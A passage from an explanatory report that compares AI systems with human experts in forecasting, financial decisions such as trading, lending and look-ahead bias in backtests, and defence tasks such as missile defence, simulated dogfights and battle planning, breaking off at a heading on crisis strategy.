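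The gap then shrank quickly. By October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 to the superforecasters' 0.081, and models had overtaken the typical member of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026 the institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

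Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports the autumn scores on ForecastBench's newer scale, where perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special preparation just over 61. The best people and the best machines were therefore almost level, but both were far from perfect foresight. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that then happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't.

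The claim of parity faces two serious objections. The first is that the human scores come from 39 superforecasters who made their predictions once, in July 2024, and the current systems have answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that this becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The second, from Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but good experimental evidence supports its point about teamwork.

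The other objection is that forecasters saw the prediction platforms' own odds for half the questions. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with those odds. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied the odds, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The entries include those of the superforecasters, so the finding weakens the case for human skill on these questions as much as the case for AI.

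Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the first objection, because people and AI answer the same new questions each season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, competed against a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the gap between the teams' scores for an event that happens is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of one team's probability to the other's. The last column of the table translates each gap into a single forecast.

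| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | If professionals say 80% and the event happens, bots say about |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 79.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest scores. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck. The teams could still differ in skill, since the spring margin of error ran from a bot lead of about 2 points to a human lead of about 5. Four of the ten professionals still ranked ahead of every bot, though luck affects individual rankings more than team scores.

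A machine can also outperform people by working faster. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He is an experienced forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, and he used to be sceptical. He still thinks AI has worse judgement than people, but says people often rely on judgement because they don't have time for proper analysis. On questions like these, AI is roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters and much faster.

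AI is not necessarily as good on every kind of question. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. The best known of them, GPT-5.4, was right 49% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, and would have done better by always answering no. But it correctly picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time. Newer models have replaced all six, so current systems may do better.

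Decisions also require forecasts of what will happen under each option, which are harder to make. A board considering a merger wants to know what profits will be if the merger goes ahead and what they will be if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

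Even a good answer to an "if" question can mislead. Companies whose profits are already falling may be more likely to merge, so low profits after mergers wouldn't show that merging caused them. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study this problem. In the game, unlike in a real company, researchers can go back to a saved point, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

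### People and machines together

Pairing a person with a machine works if each catches mistakes that the other would make. Suppose the machine from the earlier example, with a cost of 200 per mistake, hands the person its ten most doubtful cases each hour, and those include eight of the ten mistakes it would make. The machine then earns 988 − 400 = 588 an hour and the person about 8, for a total of about 596, whereas the machine alone lost 1,010. If it handed over ten cases at random, the pair would lose about 992. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from the machine's calibration, meaning how well it identifies which of its answers are doubtful. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the person is as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones.

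Forecasting offers some evidence. In results that Bastani and colleagues published in January 2026, Cassi's system improved by nearly 0.01 Brier points when it reconsidered forecasts that differed sharply from the prediction market's price. That was more than half of the gap then separating the best AI from superforecasters. Using the market price made the system more accurate, but this doesn't show that its forecasts added any information to that price.

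Dominus comes closer to comparing the machine alone, the crowd alone and the two combined. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the crowd's odds, barely above the score for always saying 50%, and 68.1 with them. Copying the odds exactly would have scored 70.9. The combination scored lower than the crowd alone because the models made good forecasts worse. Cassi's best system scored higher than copying the odds would have, which suggests that a stronger machine can improve on the crowd, but Dominus found the evidence too weak to be sure.

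Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2024 study of creative work in which all-human teams kept improving over ten rounds, while human-AI teams started with innovative ideas and then levelled off. Creative work differs from choosing between options, and the AI in the study was weaker than today's.

A person working with a machine can also make the pair's decisions worse by ignoring good advice. In another study the school describes, which covered ten kinds of decision in six countries, most people preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm. A short explanation of how algorithms work reduced that preference only modestly. Someone who prefers human decisions may overrule a machine that is right, and the pair then does worse than the machine would have done alone.

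## Decisions in finance

Computer programs have decided how to carry out most stock trades for about two decades, but no public test has shown that a language model can reliably beat the stock market on its own. Other tasks in finance fall between these two cases.

| Task | Do machines beat people? | On what measure | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing trades | Yes | Speed, and the price paid or received | Around 2000 |
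| Checking payments for fraud | Yes | Payments checked before approval | Early 1990s |
| Consumer lending | Usually, on standard loans | Defaults and profit | 1990s |
| Analysing companies | On exams and some research tasks | Exam scores, hours of work | 2024 to 2026 |
| Predicting returns | A few systems designed by specialists do | Return compared with the market | Late 1980s |
| Allocating capital | Nobody has shown it | Long-run return | – |

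### Executing trades

Execution starts once someone has decided what to buy. A pension fund that wants a million shares can't order them all at once, because sellers would notice and raise their prices, so it has to split the order into thousands of small ones and choose the time, price and exchange for each. Exchanges have fixed rules, each small order succeeds or fails within seconds, and the fund can judge the result by comparing the average price it paid with the price when it decided to buy. A poor choice on one small order costs very little. These features make execution much more like chess than like a merger, which is why machines took it over so early.

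In 2001 Das, Hanson, Kephart and Tesauro, researchers at IBM, had people and programs trade with each other in a laboratory market, and the programs consistently made larger gains. By 2010 high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for roughly half of all trading in American shares. These programs were narrow and did not use language models.

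The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 showed how much damage errors can do in high-speed trading. That day a large American fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, the program aimed to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss that afternoon. A few shares briefly traded at one cent and others at $100,000. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange paused trading for five seconds. American prosecutors later charged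 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

The broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new settings accidentally switched on. This function kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which caused all eight to malfunction.

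In the flash crash, most programs did roughly what their owners intended, and the damage came from their reactions to one another. Knight's staff made an ordinary installation mistake, which a person trading by hand would probably have noticed after a few odd purchases. Neither risk would have shown up in a program's average performance on normal days. American exchanges now pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too fast.

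### Lending and fraud checks

Banks have used statistical credit scores for decades, and there is good evidence that a machine can do better than a loan officer. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams studied a car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to its staff or to an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Because the assignment was random, easier customers can't explain the difference. The algorithm's advantage was larger on complicated loans, where one might expect human judgement to help most. But the study covers only car loans.

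Fraud checks are a clearer case, because people could never do them at the required scale. Banks have to approve or block each card payment within about a second, and they process millions a day. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, have checked payments for fraud since the early 1990s.

Even an accurate program raises many false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and that a program catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the honest payments. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. A bank can accept this if an alarm only leads to a text message asking the customer to confirm, but not if it closes the account, so here too the amount a bank can leave to the machine depends on how much harm a mistake does.

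### Analysing companies

Language models now pass the exams that human analysts take. The hardest is Level III of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, which includes written answers on managing portfolios. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), Shetty and colleagues gave a mock version to 23 models. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 79.1%, against an estimated pass mark of 63%. Later that year, *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92% on the written part. These scores are well above a bare pass, but they don't show that the models are better than working analysts, who have to find the relevant facts before reasoning about them.

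Models did worse when they had to find the facts themselves. The Finance Agent Benchmark, published in 2025 by the testing company Vals AI and its partners, has 537 questions that require searching companies' official filings. The best model at the time answered 46.8% correctly. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 61% for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have probably done better. Mercor (2026), a company that sells expert help to AI developers, found that leading models that spring often misread values from charts and were substantially less accurate when charts and images replaced typed numbers. In *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)*, the trading firm Optiver describes testing models on its intern exam and a mock assessment for traders with six months' experience. The latest models could price simple scenarios and outline basic strategies, which are skills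 beginners learn.

Research tasks with a clear method may already be different. At Davos in January 2026 Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, called AI "garbage". Fortune (2026) describes him as long one of the most prominent sceptics of AI in finance. In May he told an audience at Stanford that he had gone home one Friday "actually fairly depressed" by what it could do. According to *Ken Griffin says everyone is misinterpreting the AI revolution* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he changed his mind because a member of his staff had built a system that reads an academic finance paper, reproduces its results and tests whether they hold on new data. The system took two to three hours to do work that takes an expert six to eight weeks.

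That is roughly 100 times faster, if an expert works 40 hours a week. Griffin stressed that this was work for people with a master's degree or a PhD. But he was describing research, and people at Citadel still decide what to do with the results. He said the system had not led the firm to cut any jobs, because its researchers had plenty of other problems to work on.

### What look-ahead bias does to the best-known results

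Several famous results in which AI beats financial professionals come from backtests, which apply a strategy to past data to see how it would have done. A language model's training data may include what happened next, so its backtests are especially prone to look-ahead bias.

In July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the model Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. In a backtest that showed it the Kodak headline and asked for a forecast, its memory of the rise would have looked like great forecasting skill.

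Gao and colleagues then measured how much this kind of memory inflates results. They repeated a well-known 2023 study by Lopez-Lira and Tang, which had used language models to predict the next day's share prices from headlines, on years covered by Llama's training data. The model's forecasts did predict returns, but they worked about a third better for each standard-deviation increase in the likelihood that the model remembered the outcome. This extra accuracy disappeared for dates after the model's training ended. Lopez-Lira and Tang had tested dates after their own model's training, so the finding mainly casts doubt on the many backtests that did not. Using the same test, Gao and colleagues found a smaller effect, of about 12%, in forecasts of companies' investment spending.

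Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 companies' accounts and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. According to CXO Advisory's *AIs for Financial Statement Analysis?*, the model was right 60% of the time and human analysts 53%. Kim and colleagues had removed the companies' names and dates, and they concluded that memory did not explain the model's success. But removing names may not be enough. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models still recalled figures from before their training cutoff, despite masking and instructions not to use later knowledge. *Caution Ahead*, a study of numerical reasoning and look-ahead bias, concludes that much of AI's apparent superiority in accounting and finance comes from artefacts of the modelling. The seven-point lead is therefore probably too high, but nobody has shown that it would vanish if these problems were corrected.

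Look-ahead bias of this kind does not explain the results of the "AI analyst" that Stanford GSB describes, because the system had no memory of later news. Ed deHaan and his colleagues used it to adjust the portfolios of American mutual funds between 1990 and 2020, using only public information. It beat 93% of the managers. The average manager had beaten a benchmark by $2.8 million per quarter, and the AI analyst added $17.1 million per quarter to that. CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) explains that the system was a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, and that the researchers retrained it each year.

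But the AI analyst's designers had hindsight. Random forests were only invented in 2001, and researchers working in the 2020s know which kinds of data turned out to be useful. The AI analyst also had no rivals using the same method in the backtest. The result is good evidence that fund managers overlooked valuable public information, but weak evidence that a fund could earn as much with the same system today.

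A test of a trading rule can show a false profit if it ignores the time of day when news came out. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when it could trade only after each headline had appeared. Many headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version traded at prices from before the news.

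### Language models as traders

Live trading avoids look-ahead bias because the outcomes have not happened yet. The best-known contest, Alpha Arena, began in October 2025, when the startup Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the aim was to see whether a model could trade with minimal guidance. Ross's *Zero alpha* explains that the models could trade six cryptocurrencies and received new market data every three minutes. In a later season, eight models traded American technology shares in four contests (ThinkAdvisor, 2026).

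In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models manage a portfolio of American shares and funds and a portfolio of bets on Polymarket, using live prices for 50 trading days. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports on ten models that traded mainly currencies, starting with $100,000 each. The largest record is in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that ran two fleets of trading agents for its users. The first fleet traded memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes, with real money. The second traded other crypto contracts, mostly with simulated money.

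| Test | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies (ForkLog) | Just over two weeks, 2025 | 2 of 6 models made money; results from +22% to −59% |
| Alpha Arena, shares (ThinkAdvisor) | Two weeks | 6 of 32 results profitable; a third of the capital lost |
| LiveTradeBench, shares (Yu and colleagues) | 50 trading days, 2025 | All 21 models gained, from 1.8% to 6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket (Yu and colleagues) | 50 trading days, 2025 | 4 of 21 models gained; results from +21% to −58% |
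| Currencies (HKU Business School) | Six weeks, 2026 | From +9.9% to −15.1% |
| Memecoins (Barton and colleagues) | 21 days, 2026 | 16.2% of 3,505 accounts made money |
| Crypto contracts (Barton and colleagues) | One week in August 2026 | 15% of agents ahead, against 53% of human traders |

In LiveTradeBench, only two of the 21 models' share portfolios clearly beat the S&P 500, which rose by about 5.3% over the same dates. Most of the models lost money on Polymarket, even though AI is now nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters. A bet there makes money only if the forecast is better than the market's price, which already reflects what everyone else thinks.

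Some of the losses came from the conditions of the tests. In the memecoin game, every purchase and sale cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise by nearly 5% before an agent broke even. But the agents also made basic mistakes. In the second fleet, the typical agent borrowed to multiply its bets fivefold, whether the market was calm or volatile. About 43% of its trades were ahead by at least 3% at some point within a day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss. The fleet would have lost about $148,000 even without fees. The human traders in the comparison came from an exchange's leaderboard, which may overstate how well people trade.

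Trading too often was a common problem. In one Alpha Arena contest, Alibaba's Qwen traded 1,418 times, while the winner, Grok 4.20, traded 158 times. According to ThinkAdvisor, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such arenas, and the median model made money in only two. Most professionally managed funds fail to beat the market, so a model could be superhuman compared with the typical fund manager just by buying and holding an index fund, which requires no forecasting.

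Wang's study gives a better idea of where the models' returns come from. It replays three periods of the American stock market, including the crash of 2020, and shows the models each headline only after its publication time. It then calculates each portfolio's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned from general market movements and popular investing styles. Chance could explain the alpha in all 91 runs. The models' trades did about as well as the same trades with each share swapped for a random one from the same industry. In 2026 no model averaged a return above 8.1%, while the market fund SPY returned 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule returned 19%. Two models earned about as much without news as with it. But Wang tested small and medium-sized models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better.

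Machines can beat the market when specialists design the strategy. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which trades on statistical models, returned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). The fund's mathematicians and programmers spent decades building those models. More recently, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their trading system gained 34.5% with simulated money in under six months of 2026, while SPY gained 14.4%. The system was built to use language models, but the account ran on fixed rules, so this gain also came from a strategy that people designed.

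The public tests may also miss the best systems. ThinkAdvisor quotes Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, as saying the same agents should do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no AI trading bot with a lasting advantage, but warns that when one starts working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Anyone with a profitable system has good reason to keep it secret, so the public record is much better evidence about models that anyone can use than about what the best firms can do with them.

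### How long it takes to prove skill

Most of these tests were too short to distinguish skill from luck. Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, which takes a strategy's average yearly return, subtracts what safe government debt would have paid, and divides the result by how much the return varies. If the ratio stays constant and one year's result does not affect the next, the strength of the evidence is

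t = Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers usually want a t of at least 2, because a strategy with no skill would produce a t that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

| Sharpe ratio | Time needed to reach t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 10 | About two weeks of trading |

A ratio of 0.5 is respectable for a fund that holds shares for months, but a manager with that ratio might need 16 years to prove their skill. A high-frequency trading firm can have a far higher ratio because it makes so many small bets, so it may know within weeks whether its program works. The calculation tests skill at beating the market, rather than just earning a return, only if it uses the return above the market's.

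The highest Sharpe ratio in LiveTradeBench's stock-trading test was 2.64, for GPT-4.1. The test lasted 50 trading days, about a fifth of a year, so the t-statistic was only about 1.2. That is too low to establish that GPT-4.1 was better than holding safe government debt, let alone the market.

Testing many models makes it easier to mistake luck for skill. If 20 models have no skill and each has a 5% chance of looking skilled, the chance that at least one of them does is

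1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

That figure assumes the models' results are independent. Models trading the same shares tend to win and lose together, which lowers it, but a contest's winner still needs stronger evidence than a model tested alone. To keep the chance of any false success among the 20 models at about 5%, each would need a t-statistic of about 3. A model with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need around 36 years of results to reach that.

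Short tests can't rule out modest skill either. In Wang's study, a typical run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to stand out from chance. The average alpha over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a likely range from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models as a group probably had no useful skill at picking shares in that set-up.

### Allocating capital

Investors also have to decide how much of their money to put into shares. The models in Wang's study did this badly in the crash of 2020, selling near the bottom and buying back late, as frightened people often do. On average they held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, by which time prices had mostly recovered. Jia and colleagues found that letting language models adjust the amount of cash gave about the same return as holding a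 constant amount.

The models were much better at following someone else's policy. When Wang added one sentence to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions, asking it to hold 30% cash in uncertain or worrying markets, the model cut its shareholdings by an average of 30 percentage points, and its portfolio's worst fall from a peak shrank by 9 points. A person who knows how much risk to take could let such a model manage the details.

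Companies also allocate capital, for example when they choose between a new factory and a new product. As with mergers, a company makes too few of these choices for anyone to judge a machine by the results.

### When every rival has the same model

Even an excellent trading model might not make money for long. Suppose a company's shares cost 100, and a model correctly works out from new accounts that they are worth 105. If only one fund has the model, it can earn about 5 per share. If 50 funds have it, they all try to buy at once, and the price reaches 105 before most of them can buy, so most earn nothing even though the model is just as accurate. Wang found a similar effect with news. In 2026, trading on a headline an hour after publication made no measurable profit.

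Traders can't all beat the market, because together they make up the market. If AI made every trade, the average AI trader would earn the market's return minus its costs, however skilled it was. Profit is therefore a poor test of whether AI has become superhuman at trading in general. Price accuracy would be a better test, though it is harder to measure.

The main reply is that firms with the same model still differ in other ways. Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* argues that data, infrastructure and capital still decide who succeeds. For example, a fund that buys satellite images of car parks can give its model facts that rivals lack. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued more generally in 1980 that some profit has to remain for those who gather information. If prices already contained all information, nobody would pay to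 gather any, and prices would then stop containing it. Griffin, however, expects AI to weaken the advantages of large firms. He said that the barriers protecting companies from competitors are "being filled in at lightning speed", and that small teams will be able to challenge firms that once needed 30 or 40 employees. These views are compatible, since a shared model could wipe out the profit from reading public documents and make private data more valuable.

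Financial regulators worry more about many firms selling at once than about vanishing profits. The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 governments, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and prices move together more closely. In April 2025 the Bank of England added that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. Three suppliers provided 44% of the outside AI models that British financial firms named in a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, but only 2% of the uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests.

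The trading experiments offer some evidence for these warnings. The agents in the memecoin game all ran on the same Qwen model, and on 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. The accounts' holdings also became more alike over the three weeks, perhaps partly because the game kept removing coins. Different models behaved less alike. In Alpha Arena, where the models had identical instructions, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini readily bet on falling ones.

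However, language models herded less than people did when two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee, repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). The models relied more on their own information, which would make bubbles less likely if each firm's model had different information, but would offer little protection if they all received the same news. Using different models would not remove the danger either, since the programs in the flash crash belonged to different firms and still drove one another to trade faster.

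## Decisions in defence

Trading programs compete every day, but an air force may train for decades without fighting the war it is preparing for, so most of the evidence about AI in defence comes from trials, exercises and games. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of decision. Missile defence is the easiest to test, because engineers can fire practice missiles and count how many are intercepted. Simulators can run thousands of duels between two aircraft. Researchers can check whether software identified a target correctly if someone finds out what was really there. Experts can judge whether a plan of attack looks workable, but they can't know how the enemy would have responded. Nor can anyone rerun a nuclear crisis to see whether a different threat would have ended it sooner.

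### Missile defence

If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, the crew has about 83 seconds before it hits, and less time to deal with each missile if several arrive together. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, uses radar and fixed rules rather than a language model, and can find, track and fire at such missiles without anyone approving each shot. It reacts faster and aims better than any human gunner.

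Deciding what to shoot at is harder. According to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended in 2003, and probably hit every one. But they also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether that was correct. The review criticised the batteries' largely automatic operation, which crews had learned to trust.

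Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign. With thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very low error rate could lead to someone's death. Tests on a firing range where almost everything in the sky is a target would not have revealed the problem.

### Air combat

The best-known contest between AI and a military professional took place on 20 August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had invited eight teams to build software that could fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat a human pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that Banger had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours. He survived longer with each round but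 never hit his opponent.

The simulator told the software things that no real pilot would know. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the set-up from the point of view of the Lockheed Martin team, which came second. Fifty times a second, its program could read the enemy's position, speed, orientation and remaining "health", with no sensor errors, and adjust the controls. There were no bullets. An aircraft did damage by keeping its nose pointed at the enemy, within a cone two degrees wide, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet:

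damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500

At 500 feet the damage was 1 per second, and at 1,750 feet it was half that. An aircraft therefore did the most damage by getting close and holding a very precise aim, which suits a machine. Heron's program also did not have to follow the safety rules that Banger had trained under, such as staying at least 500 feet from other aircraft, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this gave it an advantage.

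Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that DARPA's commentator Justin Mock credited the AI program with "superhuman aiming ability". That was a fair description, since the program was compared with a highly trained pilot and measured by hits in a simulated gunfight. Mock also stressed that the result applied only to "this limited area, in this specific scenario".

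DARPA then moved to real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights, and in the final month it fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Two pilots sat in the X-62A in case something went wrong. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials would not say who won, citing national security. They did say that there were still gaps between simulated and real flight, as DARPA (2023) had reported after earlier flights. The tests show that AI can fly a dogfight in a real jet under supervision, but there is no public evidence that it can beat a good pilot in real flight.

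Later tests removed one of the simulator's advantages. AIAA's *Lockheed Martin Achieves AI-Powered Fighter Intercepts in Historic Flight Tests* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew the X-62A to intercept a live target several times, using data from a sensor on the aircraft. Intercepting a target doesn't show who would win the fight that follows. DARPA is also working on combat beyond visual range, where a pilot has to infer what the enemy is doing from incomplete signals. James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force's test pilot school at the time of the dogfight, told DARPA that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone could trust combat AI in a real war.

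### Identifying targets

Software can search far more images than any team of analysts, but it does not necessarily identify objects in them more accurately. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Newer software is probably more accurate, but no comparable figures are public.

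The enemy will also try to fool the system. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes engineers who spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed a moving box. A modern model would probably recognise a somersaulting Marine, but opponents will look for tricks that work on modern models too. A test on ordinary images can't measure how well a system works against people trying to deceive it.

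### Planning

A course of action is a planning option that sets out which forces do what, when and where. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, of about two weeks each to test whether software could help staff produce these options faster. Companies had to deliver working software during the experiment, with officers beside them, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

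Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the results of the first two experiments. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), by Henley of the Air Force's public affairs staff, gives the official account of the third. In 2026 a larger experiment, MASH, combined the tasks of the first three, as Henley explains in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

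| Experiment | Task | People without the software | With the software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions against a target | – | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Disputed |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |
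| MASH, 2026 | All three | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | No share published |

In DASH 2 the software took 0.8 seconds per option and people took 320, so the software was 400 times faster. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the programme, told reporters that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He told The War Zone that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, where the sensor would not work properly (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). An officer in a hurry could easily miss such a mistake, because the rest of the plan would look sensible.

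The official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was more favourable and described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It said one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90% in one case. Both accounts could be accurate, since people's plans contain errors too.

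Software can produce solutions faster than people can check them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one minute per solution, an officer would need 100 hours to check 6,000. The officer could check only the few that the software ranked highest, but the final choice would then depend heavily on how well the software ranks solutions.

DASH 3 produced the most striking figures, 97% against 48%, but they compare the best of several tools with people working in unusually difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained these conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting warship, and put them under time pressure.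 One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the data and reformatted the briefing documents so that its software could read them.

The software had no experience of these problems either, and both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. People forgot or misremembered details when they had to decide, whereas "the computer does not forget," as Ohlund put it. That advantage would also help in a war, when staff are tired and the problem is unfamiliar. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can outperform overloaded planners, but weak evidence that it can outperform experienced ones at their usual work.

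A commander needs only one good plan. Suppose people again produced three options, each with a 48% chance of being valid, independently of the others. The chance that at least one was valid would be

1 − 0.52³ ≈ 86%

So the people would have had a workable plan more than 48% of the time, if someone could tell which of the three was workable.

The evaluators judged whether each plan was workable, not whether it would have defeated an enemy who was also making plans. The simulation could not fully include weather, the cause in Claude's infrared example, so organisers announced its effects themselves. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" that gave staff a good starting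 point.

The later experiments provide less evidence about quality. The figure for MASH comes from one officer's comparison of his own team's work with and without the tool. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers another DASH experiment, held in July 2026, but does not report times or the share of plans that were valid. Ohlund said that future experiments would involve ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems would be more realistic but much harder to score.

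### Crisis strategy

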